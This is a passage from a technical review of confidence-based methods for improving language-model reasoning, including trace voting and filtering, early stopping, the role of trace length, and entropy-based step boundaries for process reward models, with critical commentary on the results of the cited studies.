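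The comparison also favors the new method because it generates many continuations, while the baseline generates only one trace. The researchers limited each generation to 8,192 new tokens, so a continuation from a 6,000-token prefix could reach about 14,000 tokens in total, while the original trace had to stop at 8,192. Some of the gain may therefore also come from having more room to finish.

Iwase and colleagues reimplemented the method and compared it with majority voting on GPT-OSS-20B, giving each a million tokens per problem. The method scored higher on HMMT, a mathematics competition (77.8% against 77.5%), but lower on AIME 2025 (88.6% against 89.6%) and FrontierScience (51.8% against 52.3%). Continuations of one trace share its early steps, so an early mistake can affect nearly all of them, while independent traces have a better chance of avoiding it.

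Hammoud and colleagues also found that answers varied less on problems the model solved. Zhao sampled five answers after each step and looked at the order of the changes in their entropy. The table compares traces whose entropy never rose with all the others.

| Test | Traces with no rise | Accuracy with no rise | Accuracy of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 300 GSM8K problems | 74% | 68.8% | 46.8% |
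| Qwen2.5-7B, all 1,319 GSM8K test problems | 68% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 27% | 63.7% | 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B, 300 GSM8K problems | 40% | 72.3% | 37.6% |

Something seems to have gone wrong in the run behind the headline result, the 21.9-point difference in the first row. The model solved 63% of the 300 problems in that run but about 90% of the full set, and a random sample of 300 should land within about four points of the full result. Three reruns with other random seeds gave differences of 5.2 to 13.8 points. The 11.5-point difference on the full test set is therefore a more believable figure for GSM8K.

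Accuracy also fell as the number of entropy rises increased. On MATH-500, it was 63.7% with no rises, 43.4% with one, 24.2% with two and 9.7% with three or more. In the 300-problem run, the total fall in entropy from start to finish had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.06). The answer settled quickly in some wrong traces, which produced a large fall.

Zhao used one trace per problem, so these comparisons are between different problems, and a steady fall could just mean the problem was easy. To check this, Zhao grouped the problems by how well three independent traces agreed. The difference was still 18 to 24 points within each group, so difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation, but this check used the questionable 300-problem run.

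Even if the signal is real, voting over a few traces may be a better use of tokens. In the same run, Zhao kept each method's answers to only the 74% of problems it ranked as most reliable. Three-trace voting was right on 70.6% of its problems and used about 830 tokens per problem. The entropy method was right on 68.8% and used around 1,500.

Zhao contrasts the entropy pattern with token-based confidence, which drifted further from accuracy at later steps. This drift is weaker evidence against token probabilities than it looks, because average confidence barely changed after the first step. At that step, confidence was about 0.81 for every problem and 63% of the answers were right, so a gap of about 0.18 was inevitable. The gap grew to 0.312 at the eighth step mostly because traces with at least eight steps were right only about half the time.

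### Whether a break in agreement marks the faulty step

Suppose that nearly all continuations from the first two steps of a trace end in 12, but after step 3 most of them end in 10. This change locates the mistake at step 3 only if the model was likely to get the right answer before that step and the mistake changed the final answers immediately.

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested a more favorable version of this idea, in which the correct answers were known. They took wrong traces by two Qwen3 reasoning models on hard mathematics problems and sampled continuations from prefixes throughout each trace. They then looked for the first step from which the continuations' success rate stayed at or below 10% for the rest of the trace.

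More than half of the wrong traces had no such turning point, because the success rate was at most 10% at every prefix, including the problem statement alone. A smaller group remained recoverable throughout, so they had no turning point either. In the remaining traces, the turning point tended to come late, and the success rate just before it was usually already low.

The turning point can also differ from the step that contains the mistake. For example, suppose a model makes a sign error at step 3 but usually catches it when checking its work. The success rate of continuations might stay high until the model skips the check at step 20, which would make step 20 the turning point even though a person checking the algebra would mark step 3.

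Without known answers, a break might also be a move from one wrong answer to another, or from a wrong answer to the right one. Agreement can also break down in a trace that has already solved the problem, because reasoning models often reach an answer and then try further solutions in the same trace. *FoE* reports sampling 100 continuations from each of several cuts within the first and later solutions. Fewer than 1% of continuations from the first solution went wrong. The error rate was substantially higher for later solutions, even when the original answer had been right.

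Zhao had no step labels, so the entropy results don't show whether entropy rises at mistaken steps either. When the answers stop agreeing, it is reasonable to sample the problem again, but the disagreement is weak evidence about which step is wrong.

### Errors that the continuations share

Agreement doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, such as canceling the 5s in 15/54. The model keeps reaching the same wrong answer, so prefix consistency gives that answer full weight, and the trace also passes Zhao's test.

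Such stable wrong answers are common. In Zhao's 300-problem run, 31.2% of the traces with no rise in entropy were wrong. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B repeated its wrong answers 61.7% of the time, and Iwase and colleagues list stable wrong answers as a limitation of their method. Cutting the reasoning earlier helps if the model can avoid the mistake on a new attempt, but not if it would make the same mistake from the beginning.

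Agreement on answers also can't detect the invalid step in the 16/64 solution, because the answer is correct. Comparing the reasoning in different traces may do better. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026), which uses agreement in reasoning as an extra training reward, reports a blind comparison of traces with verified correct answers. Traces whose reasoning had less in common with the others contained more unresolved errors, such as faulty operations and misused conditions. But this method also depends on most traces being sound. If most of them canceled the 6s, a trace that correctly divided both numbers by 16 would have the least in common with the others.

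## Voting and pruning experiments that need no training

DeepConf, from Fu and colleagues, uses only token probabilities, without the extra continuations that prefix consistency requires. One version filters out low-confidence traces after the model has finished them, and the other stops them partway through, which also saves tokens.

### Filtering finished traces

The offline algorithm works as follows:

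1. The model writes a set of traces for one problem, usually 512.
2. A program scores each trace with one of the confidence measures described earlier, such as tail confidence.
3. It keeps the top 10% or the top 90% of traces and discards the rest.
4. It adds up the scores of the remaining traces for each answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

The scores act as weights in step 4, but they are usually too similar to change the result. Suppose 45 traces give the correct answer, with scores averaging 17.5, and 55 give the same wrong answer, with scores averaging 16.5. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If all 100 traces vote, the wrong answer wins by 907.5 to 787.5. If a filter keeps only the ten highest-scoring traces, about eight of them give the correct answer, so it wins easily. But if the 55 lower-scoring traces were the correct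 ones, the same filter would turn a correct majority into a wrong answer.

Fu and colleagues tested five open models on four mathematics competitions and three of those models on GPQA, for a total of 23 model-benchmark combinations. For each problem they generated 4,096 traces, drew 512 of them at random, and repeated the draw 64 times. The table shows average accuracy over the 23 combinations, and the ranges cover different confidence measures.

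| Traces that vote | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All, unweighted (majority voting) | 83.0% |
| All, weighted by confidence | 83.0–83.2% |
| Top 90%, weighted | 82.6–83.4% |
| Top 10%, weighted | 83.5–84.6% |
| Top 10%, weighted, using only confidence in the first tenth of the trace | 81.9% |

Weighting alone added at most 0.2 percentage points. Discarding 90% of the traces added as much as 1.6, so most of the gain comes from the filter. These figures are averages, and the results vary widely between models and problem sets. The next table shows some results with tail confidence and a 10% filter.

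| Model and problems | Majority voting | Top 10% by tail confidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 75.7% |

The best-known of these results is the 99.9% on AIME 2025. Each competition has 30 problems, so the improvement from 97.0% is about one problem, and the loss on HMMT is slightly more than one. Repeating the draw 64 times reduces the noise from sampling traces, but each competition still has only 30 problems. The gain for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT is more impressive, at about four problems.

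A different confidence measure would not have prevented the loss on HMMT. Fu and colleagues report nine versions of the 10% filter for GPT-OSS-120B. All nine raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2025, to between 97.4% and 99.9%, but lowered it on HMMT, to between 80.3% and 92.6%. They attribute such losses to problems where the model is confident in a wrong answer, and they recommend keeping 90% of the traces when stability matters most. Keeping 90% is safer mainly because it changes accuracy so little. In a separate comparison of 20 combinations, using lowest group confidence, the 90% filter never changed the best accuracy by more than 0.73 points, while the 10% filter raised it in 12 and lowered it in eight.

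### Stopping traces early

The online algorithm uses lowest group confidence:

1. The model writes 16 complete warm-up traces for the problem.
2. From their scores, the program sets a cutoff that roughly the top 10% of traces would pass (DeepConf-low) or the top 90% (DeepConf-high).
3. The model writes more traces. If the average confidence of the last 2,048 tokens falls below the cutoff, the program stops the trace and gives it no vote.
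4. Sampling ends when one answer has at least 95% of the weighted vote, or when the total reaches 512 traces.

With only 16 warm-up traces, the strict cutoff depends on the two or three most confident ones. This seems to work well enough, since accuracy with 8, 16 or 32 warm-up traces usually stayed within a percentage point of the offline filter's.

DeepConf-low reduced token use most for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, from 323 million to 49 million (84.7%), while accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. Across all 23 combinations, it used 44% to 85% fewer tokens. Accuracy rose in 15, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. The largest drop, 4.4 points, was again for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025.

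Much of the saving comes from stopping sampling once the answers reach consensus, which has little to do with confidence. The table shows the savings for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024 compared with majority voting over 512 traces.

| Version | Tokens saved by stopping weak traces | Tokens saved when sampling also ends at consensus |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf-low | 30% | 67% |
| DeepConf-high | 3% | 56% |

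Majority voting could also stop at consensus, but the baseline in these tests always used all 512 traces. DeepConf-high discards few traces, so its results suggest that plain voting with the same stopping rule would save roughly half the tokens. The strict cutoff saves additional tokens, but fewer than the headline figure suggests. If it stopped 90% of the traces after the warm-up, each stop saved only about a third of the tokens in an average trace.

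### Trace length as a rival explanation

Wrong traces are often longer than correct ones. Longer traces also have more windows that might score low, so a filter based on lowest group confidence might mostly select short traces.

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* tests this possibility on 8,000 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 16 traces for each of 200 MATH-500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems. It calculates the within-problem AUROC of several scores, using only the 31 MATH-500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems that had both correct and incorrect finished traces.

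To remove the effect of length, the researcher subtracted each problem's average from both the confidence score and the logarithm of trace length. The researcher then fitted a linear regression of the score on log length and ranked the traces by their residuals.

| Ranking | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest trace first | 0.636 | 0.715 |
| Lowest group confidence | 0.625 | 0.585 |
| Lowest group confidence, length removed | 0.520 | 0.486 |

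On GSM8K, length tied with lowest group confidence and beat mean confidence, which scored 0.595. On MATH-500, length clearly beat lowest group confidence. With length removed, lowest group confidence was no better than chance on either set, though the 95% interval for MATH-500 is 0.372 to 0.607, so a modest signal could still exist.

Length has a surprisingly strong effect, given that each average covers 2,048 tokens. This is because token confidence drifts slowly over long stretches, and the averages keep much of that drift. If the confidence of each token varied independently, averaging would shrink the variation by a factor of about 45, and a few extra windows would hardly matter.

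The researcher confirmed this within single traces. As MATH-500 traces grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, their lowest group confidence fell by 0.74 on average. When the researcher shuffled each trace's confidence values, which destroys the drift, it fell by only 0.15. In artificial signals with the same pattern of drift but random timing, it fell by 1.10. Slow drift is therefore enough to produce a low-scoring window, even if the reasoning contains no mistake.

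The study has several limitations. On GSM8K, 75% of the finished traces were shorter than 2,048 tokens, so each had only one window and its lowest group confidence equaled its mean confidence. The study also used a much smaller model than most of those Fu and colleagues tested, and easier problems. Tail confidence, which produced the 99.9% result, averages confidence over a fixed number of tokens at the end of a trace, so extra windows can't lower it.

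Removing the effect of length may also remove some real information, because difficulty with a problem may make a model both write more and be less confident. Even so, a confidence score is only worth using if it adds information beyond length, which anyone can measure without access to token probabilities.

The study's voting results are less informative than its rankings. On MATH-500, the full vote reached 92.0% accuracy, and filtering by any of the scores gave between 89.0% and 92.0%. Only 92.5% of the problems had at least one correct trace, so the best possible filter could have gained just one problem. GSM8K had more room, since the full vote reached 91.0% accuracy and 98.0% of the problems had at least one correct trace. Filtering there gave between 87.7% and 93.3%, and no score was consistently better than the full vote.

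Early stopping did no better than generating fewer traces. At half the full token budget on MATH-500, voting over fewer complete traces was 90.0% accurate, versus 88.4% for the best confidence-based stopping rule. On GSM8K, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other at moderate budgets. This was a hard test for early stopping because four of the 16 traces were warm-ups that had to run to the end. DeepConf's own tests used only 16 warm-up traces out of up to 512.

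Length is also a poor stopping rule. Ending every trace at a fixed number of tokens did far worse than the other methods because it removed long traces that would have reached the correct answer.

### Other models and other filters

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, found a signal that may be less dependent on length. In correct traces, confidence tended to rise more between the start and the end than in wrong ones. They therefore score each trace as

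mean confidence + β × (confidence in the last tenth − confidence in the first tenth)

They then multiply each answer's average score by the square root of its number of traces. This gives confidence more influence than ordinary weighting does. In the earlier example of a 55 to 45 vote, the smaller group needs an average score only 1.11 times the larger group's to win, instead of 1.22 times.

With 512 traces per problem, the method averaged 74.6% across four models and four competitions. Majority voting averaged 69.2%, weighting by mean confidence averaged 69.8%, and DeepConf's 10% filter with tail confidence averaged 72.9%. Each model attempted 120 problems, so the lead over DeepConf is eight of 480 results.

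Wang and colleagues checked for a length effect by dividing each problem's traces into a shorter and a longer half and voting within each. Their method kept its advantage in both halves. This is some evidence that confidence adds information beyond length, though the control is weaker than a statistical adjustment because lengths still vary within each half.

The method still needs some labels, because setting β for each model takes problems with known answers. Wang and colleagues also excluded Qwen3 models, arguing that the models' training controls entropy in a way that disrupts the pattern. A confidence signal may therefore stop working when a developer changes how a model is trained.

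Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, got much weaker results from DeepConf's filters. They used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as the length study, with 128 traces per question, on 300 questions each from GSM8K, MATH and the science subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Keeping 90% of the traces never changed the number of correct answers by more than one. Keeping 10% lowered accuracy on all three sets. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.7% when filtering by tail confidence and to 73.3% when filtering by the weakest windows.

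Liu and colleagues suggest that 13 traces, a tenth of 128, are too few for a reliable vote. Their small neural network, which takes the whole sequence of confidence values as input, did slightly better than majority voting, but they trained it on traces labeled as correct or incorrect.

The number of traces probably isn't the whole explanation, because *Believe Your Model* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) obtained clear gains with 128 traces. Its method, DistriVoting, varies the share of traces it keeps from question to question. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the confidence scores and keeps the traces that belong to the curve centered on higher confidence. It then uses the discarded traces to choose a likely wrong answer, removes that answer from the remaining pool unless it already leads there, and votes again. The table shows average accuracy on GPQA and four competitions.

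| Method | DeepSeek-R1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 73.1% | 73.9% |
| All traces, weighted | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| Top 50%, weighted | 74.8% | 75.2% |
| Higher curve only, weighted | 76.6% | 75.8% |
| Full DistriVoting | 77.0% | 76.0% |

Here too, most of the gain comes from filtering, and weighting adds almost nothing. Choosing the retention rate separately for each question seems to help. Yang and colleagues found that the best fixed rate for Qwen3-8B was 6%, 9%, 36%, 42% or 96%, depending on the problem set. Finding those rates requires known answers, so a user with new problems would have to guess. Fitting the bell curves avoids the guess but requires enough traces. With only eight traces per question, DistriVoting was no better than keeping the top half.

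All of these methods need traces that make different mistakes. Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026), in *Adapter Thickets*, show that ordinary training can reduce that variety. As they trained Llama-3.1-8B with verifiable rewards, the correlation between errors in different samples rose from 0.28 to 0.46. Single-trace accuracy improved from 30.0% to 38.9%, but the accuracy of a 160-trace vote peaked at 58.5% and then fell to 51.5%, below the 55.6% it had scored before this training.

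Training also tended to reduce the share of problems with at least one correct trace. A confidence filter can't select a correct answer that was never generated, so filters may help less as models are trained further. To preserve variety, Williams and colleagues divided the same training data among several small add-on modules, called adapters, and combined their answers by voting. With 16 adapters, the Llama vote reached 57.0%.

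### From whole traces to single steps

A gain in voting shows that a signal tends to favor traces with the correct final answer over other attempts at the same problem, but not that it responds to wrong steps. Trace length ranked GSM8K traces as well as lowest group confidence did, even though length can't indicate which step is wrong.

The most useful confidence values may come long after the mistake. Liu and colleagues found that confidence in short windows near the end of a trace generally predicted its correctness better than confidence in earlier windows. In Fu and colleagues' tests, filtering by confidence in the first tenth of a trace made the vote worse. Yet Zhu and colleagues, using the same small model as Liu and colleagues on different problems, found that more than 85% of failures began in the first 30% of a trace. Low confidence at the end may therefore reflect doubt about the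 conclusion and reveal little about where the reasoning went wrong.

Local drops in confidence are also ambiguous. Fu and colleagues argue that repeated low-confidence words such as "wait" and "however" disrupt the reasoning and lead to errors. In the MATH-500 traces from *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, confidence at words like "Wait" fell to about 1.3 standard deviations below the trace's average and recovered over about 50 tokens. The drop had the same shape in correct and incorrect traces, and incorrect traces contained only slightly more of these words (6.7 per thousand tokens, compared with 5.8). When "wait" begins a correction, stopping the trace there would discard the correction.

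Yang and colleagues instead prompted the model to reconsider when its confidence fell. They calculated the average confidence of each step as the model wrote, and inserted a short phrase telling it to reflect if that average was lower than the previous step's and well below a running average. Combined with DistriVoting, this raised average accuracy from 77.0% to 77.8% for DeepSeek-R1-8B and from 76.0% to 76.5% for Qwen3-32B. The baseline traces had no inserted phrases, so the gain could come from extra reflection at any point. Inserting the same phrases after randomly chosen steps would show whether the drops in confidence matter.

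Web agents provide a closer test of step selection because they can vote on every action. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-OSS-120B operate a browser and propose several actions at each step. With ten proposals per step and majority voting, the agent completed 43.2% of the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite. With the best of three DeepConf variants it completed 43.8%, a difference of one task, and with the other two it completed 42.4% and 40.6%.

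On Online-Mind2Web, which has longer tasks, the DeepConf variants completed 18.3% to 20.0% of them with ten proposals. That was slightly better than majority voting (17.9%) but worse than taking a single proposal without a vote (22.6%). On GoBrowse, where the tasks are shorter and easier, DeepConf reached 90.3% with 20 proposals, compared with 87.8% for majority voting.

Agreement among the proposals was more useful on WebArena-Lite. Lee and colleagues calculated the entropy of the vote at each step and asked the model to choose among the proposals only when the vote was split. This method completed 45.5% of the tasks at their default threshold and 47.9% at the best one. Asking the model to choose at every step completed 44.0%, partly because it sometimes overruled a correct consensus. In one task, nine of ten proposals were to scroll down, which was correct, but the model clicked on the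 wrong product category and never recovered.

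## Dividing reasoning into steps by confidence

A step's score depends on where the step begins and ends. Most process reward models rely on fixed delimiters, such as line breaks or "Step 1" markers, which follow the layout of a solution more than its logic. Two inferences on one line therefore share a single score, and a calculation that runs over three lines receives some of its scores before it is finished.

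The number of steps also matters, because some methods score a trace by its lowest-scoring step. Suppose a PRM wrongly gives a low score to 5% of sound steps, independently of one another. A sound trace with five steps would have no low scores 77% of the time, but one with 20 steps would have none only 36% of the time. The same reasoning can therefore rank lower just because it has more line breaks.

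Several groups have tried placing step boundaries where the model is unsure of the next token, assuming that these are the decision points. The substitution tests showed that only some uncertain tokens are decision points.

### Cutting after unlikely tokens

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, use the probability of each sampled token:

1. A model writes 30 responses to each training problem, and a program removes duplicates.
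2. The program sets a probability cutoff so that about 2% of all tokens fall below it.
3. It ends a step after every token below the cutoff, and at the end of the response.
4. The model writes eight continuations from the end of each step, and the program labels the step by Math-Shepherd's hard rule. For code, a continuation counts as correct if it passes every test.
5. A second model learns to predict these labels.

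The method differs from Math-Shepherd only in where it places step boundaries. The 2% figure comes from a claim about the share of human thinking that is deep, and that claim has no obvious bearing on tokens.

Ending the step just after the unlikely token makes sense because all the continuations then share that token, as in a substitution test. The label therefore reflects the choice of that token.

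In the mathematics data, which a Mistral model wrote, about one formula token in nine ended a step, compared with one token in fifty overall. Conjunctions accounted for 29% of the cuts and formula tokens for 21%. Line breaks accounted for 2.7% of the cuts, less than their 3.9% share of the tokens. In data from a Llama model, however, line breaks made up 2.5% of the tokens and 6.7% of the cuts, so whether they are overrepresented among the cuts depends on the model.

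In the code data, 80% of the cuts fell in comments, mostly ones that planned the next lines. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model has low confidence when planning, because they count only 19% of the tokens as comments. But in their detailed figures, comments make up 20% of the lines and 74% of the tokens. By that count, comments contain only slightly more cuts than their length would predict.

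The researchers estimate that their labeled mathematics data cost less than 70% as much as the data for Math-Shepherd or ER-PRM, another open reward model. Part of the saving over ER-PRM comes from running eight continuations per step instead of 16, rather than from the step boundaries. The code data offer a clearer comparison. Solutions averaged 14.4 lines but only 5.69 confidence-based steps, so labeling a solution takes about 46 continuations by step, compared with 115 by line. Any other rule that divided solutions into equally few steps would save as many continuations.

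In best-of-N selection, the AdaptiveStep PRM built on Llama outperformed both baselines in three of four tests. A second experiment used the PRMs to guide text generation. Whenever the most likely token had a probability below the cutoff, the PRM scored the leading candidates and picked one. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Model and problems | No guidance | Math-Shepherd | ER-PRM | AdaptiveStep (Llama) |
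|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GSM8K | 77.1% | 75.7% | 75.1% | 79.5% |
| Mistral, MATH-500 | 25.0% | 27.6% | 27.8% | 28.6% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 81.8% | 81.7% | 81.6% | 83.5% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 38.8% | 41.0% | 38.6% | 42.0% |

This test favors AdaptiveStep because the PRMs are scoring at the kind of token where AdaptiveStep's training steps end, whereas Math-Shepherd's PRM was trained to score finished lines. The PRMs also differ in training data and base model. An AdaptiveStep PRM built on Mistral, like Math-Shepherd's, scored 26.8% in the second row, below Math-Shepherd's 27.6%.

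The exact scoring positions may not matter much after training. When Liu and colleagues scored traces at five random positions instead of at the low-confidence tokens, best-of-64 accuracy went from 90.5% to 90.2% with the Llama PRM and from 85.8% to 87.0% with the Mistral PRM. They did not change where the training data was split.

For code, guidance raised accuracy from 26.3% to 28.0% on 175 LeetCode problems, a gain of three problems, and from 19.2% to 19.9% on LiveCodeBench. In best-of-N selection, the code PRM beat a model trained only on the outcomes of the same solutions. That suggests step labels are useful, but it doesn't show that dividing steps by confidence works better than dividing them at line breaks.

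### Branching at high-entropy tokens

*More Bang for the Buck* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces EDU-PRM, which uses entropy both to generate solutions and to divide them into steps. The model writes greedily, always taking the most likely token, until the entropy of the next token exceeds 1.0. It then branches on the two most likely tokens and continues greedily from each. The text between two branch points is a step. EDU-PRM labels each step with Math-Shepherd's soft rule, using the finished solutions that contain the step as continuations.

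The method needs no separate continuations, because each finished solution is also a training example. The researchers used it to generate up to 100 solutions for each of 7,500 MATH problems.

The method ignores entropy at symbols such as opening brackets to avoid splits that reflect only formatting. This may remove some real forks, since in the electricity problem discussed earlier, an opening parenthesis led to a different answer than the word "by".

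The cutoff can also miss important choices. The entropy of a choice between two tokens is at most 0.69 nats, which is below the cutoff, so a model choosing only between a plus and a minus sign would never trigger a branch. Uncertainty among several connecting words can pass the cutoff more easily. The most common branch points included "then", "if", "thus" and "so", and some of these choices were probably between synonyms.

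Cao and colleagues tested how well the PRMs classified whole ProcessBench solutions as correct or incorrect, not how well they located the first error. Half the solutions were correct, so guessing would score 50%. For comparison, they retrained Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, a tree-search method, using the same problems and the same 72-billion-parameter base model. They also trained a version of EDU-PRM that kept the entropy rule but sampled tokens randomly between branch points, at a temperature of 0.7.

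| Training method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 74.5% | 77.8% | 71.0% |
| OmegaPRM | 90.5% | 79.8% | 66.1% |
| EDU-PRM, random sampling between branches | 71.0% | 76.4% | 69.7% |
| EDU-PRM, greedy between branches | 94.2% | 88.4% | 77.2% |

EDU-PRM with random sampling did slightly worse than Math-Shepherd on all three sets. Entropy boundaries therefore brought no gain on their own, and the large improvement came from combining them with greedy decoding. The pattern was the same for best-of-64 selection on OlympiadBench, where Math-Shepherd scored 24.7%, EDU-PRM with random sampling 24.1% and the greedy version 30.2%. Greedy decoding may help because two branches then start to differ at a known token, and no later random choices obscure that token's effect.

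The advantage disappeared with a 7-billion-parameter base model. The greedy version scored between 51.7% and 56.2% on the three sets, below Math-Shepherd on each.

The greedy 72-billion-parameter PRM also came close to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading open model, with 1.5% of its step-level training data, according to Cao and colleagues. But the two models' developers generated and labeled solutions differently, so the smaller amount of data can't be credited to the step boundaries.

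### Cutting at spaced entropy peaks

*PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) divides traces into segments during reinforcement learning. It finds the five tokens with the highest entropy in a trace and goes through them from left to right, dropping any that is fewer than ten tokens after the last one kept. Each remaining token begins a new segment, so even a long trace has at most six segments.

An existing PRM then scores each segment from 0 to 1. Every token in the segment receives the advantage

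(segment score − 0.5) / 0.289 + (final reward − group mean)

The final reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, before a penalty for long responses. If the answer is correct and the group mean is 0, the tokens in a segment scored 0.9 have an advantage of 2.38, while those in a segment scored 0.2 have an advantage of −0.04. Where the response is cut into segments therefore affects which tokens training reinforces.

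To see how the rules differ, suppose a shop has 40 apples, sells 15 and then receives 12. A model writes this solution, in which the second minus sign should be a plus:

1. The shop starts with 40 apples and sells 15, so 40 − 15 = 25 remain.
2. Then it receives 12 more, so 25 − 12 = 13.

Counting each word, number, symbol and line break as one token, the solution has 32 tokens. Suppose these five have the highest entropy, and every other token has a probability above 0.8:

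| Position | Token | Probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | "so" | 0.35 | 1.10 |
| 17 | "remain" | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 20 | "Then" | 0.60 | 1.09 |
| 26 | "so" | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 28 | "−" | 0.40 | 0.67 |

With a probability cutoff of 0.45, AdaptiveStep cuts after the first "so" and after the wrong minus sign:

- The shop starts with 40 apples and sells 15, so
- 40 − 15 = 25 remain. Then it receives 12 more, so 25 −
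- 12 = 13.

PRPO keeps the peak at position 11, drops those at 17 and 20 because they are too close to it, keeps 26 and drops 28:

- The shop starts with 40 apples and sells 15,
- so 40 − 15 = 25 remain. Then it receives 12 more,
- so 25 − 12 = 13.

AdaptiveStep tests the wrong sign as soon as the model writes it, but puts it in the same step as a correct subtraction. PRPO cuts at "so" and ignores the sign, which in this case isolates the faulty calculation. Splitting at the line break also puts the error in a separate step, but that step includes a correct statement about the delivery. The best rule depends on whether the aim is to test one choice or to give a PRM a complete calculation to judge.

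Ding and colleagues compared ways to divide reasoning into steps while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Cutting at entropy peaks led to 64.4% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 29.8% for equal-length segments and 2.4% for random cuts. GRPO with no step scores reached 61.2%.

Ding and colleagues attribute the low scores to arbitrary segments that mix right and wrong reasoning, so training rewards some mistakes and punishes some good steps. This is probably only part of the reason, because each trace has at most six segments, and segments that long will often mix the two even when the cuts are at entropy peaks. Arbitrary cuts may also give the PRM fragments unlike anything it saw in training. The low scores show that bad boundaries can ruin a training run, but the researchers did not test line breaks, the usual alternative.

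The 3.2-point gain over GRPO also reflects scores from a separate 7-billion-parameter PRM. Adding that PRM's average score to the final reward, without giving each segment its own advantage, gave 64.0% accuracy, which differs from PRPO's result by two of the 500 problems.

### Comparisons with keywords and paragraph breaks

A fair test of boundaries would change only the positions of the cuts and keep the traces, labeling method and total number of continuations the same. The total matters because making fewer cuts leaves more continuations for each one. In the LeetCode example, the 115 continuations needed to label every line would allow about 20 for each confidence-based step instead of eight, making the labels less noisy. None of the PRM studies above ran this test, but two studies with other aims compared boundaries more directly.

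Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly by penalizing traces with many segments. One version split traces at words from a fixed list. The other smoothed the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens and split traces at low points. It filtered out some low points because models often have low confidence in digits and single characters even where no new segment begins. AdaptiveStep, in contrast, treats uncertainty inside formulas as valuable.

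Splitting the reasoning by confidence led to 64.91% accuracy, and splitting it at keywords led to 64.72%. With GRPO as the training algorithm, the figures were 64.81% and 64.63%. The test had 1,080 answers, so each gap is two answers. Song and colleagues also used a smaller penalty with the confidence splits and reported the best checkpoint of each run. The two methods are effectively tied, although the confidence method is more practical because it doesn't need a new word list for each language. The experiment also provides little evidence about step scores, because training used only the number of segments.

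In the other comparison, ordinary paragraphs worked better as steps. Yang and colleagues tried several ways to choose the steps after which their program checks confidence and may tell the model to reflect. The table shows DeepSeek-R1-8B's average single-trace accuracy on five problem sets.

| Step boundary | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Paragraph break | 67.06% |
| Line break | 65.95% |
| High-entropy token, at least 200 tokens per step | 63.06% |
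| Fixed window of 256 to 2,048 tokens | 62.70–64.99% |

Yang and colleagues added the 200-token minimum because cutting at every token with an entropy above 0.672 made the steps too short. That cutoff comes from the study of forking tokens, where one token in five exceeded it. Because such tokens are so common, cutting at the first one after each 200-token minimum is close to using a fixed window. The combined rule's accuracy was almost the same as the 256-token window's 62.97%.

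This is evidence against only one entropy rule. A rule that chooses peaks by height, as in PRPO, might do better. The four-point advantage of paragraph breaks comes mostly from GPQA, the largest of the five sets, where they scored 62.71% and the entropy rule scored 57.37%. On HMMT 2025 the gap was only 0.31 points.

### Combining delimiters with entropy

*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) objects that rules based only on entropy fall into a "trap of synonyms", the weakness of token entropy discussed earlier. It also objects to relying only on keywords, because they reflect how people organize their reasoning and may not suit a model.

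Their method first cuts the trace at every line break or similar marker. It then repeatedly merges the two neighboring segments with the lowest combined entropy until it reaches a chosen number of segments. For example, if four lines have total entropies of 2, 1, 6 and 5, and the target is three segments, it merges the first two. This groups routine lines together and keeps lines in which the model was less certain separate.

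This keeps the program from cutting a sentence in the middle just because "so" and "thus" were both likely. But it solves only part of the synonym problem, because a line with many interchangeable words still has high entropy and tends to stay separate. The program also can't divide a line that contains two inferences, because it only merges lines after the first stage.

Ielanskyi and colleagues divided the final reward among a trace's segments according to how much each segment changed the probability of a reference answer and a reference solution. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way scored 90.8% on AIME 2024 and 58.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 85.0% and 60.0% for GRPO. The comparison covers the whole method, including the extra information in the reference solutions. They did not train a version with plain line breaks, so the contribution of the merging is unknown.

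These methods all choose step boundaries without labels, but they need labels to give feedback on the steps. AdaptiveStep and EDU-PRM label steps by checking continuations against known answers or program tests. PRPO checks final answers and also needs a trained PRM. RREDCoT's main experiment used a worked solution for each problem.

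## Training process reward models without correct answers

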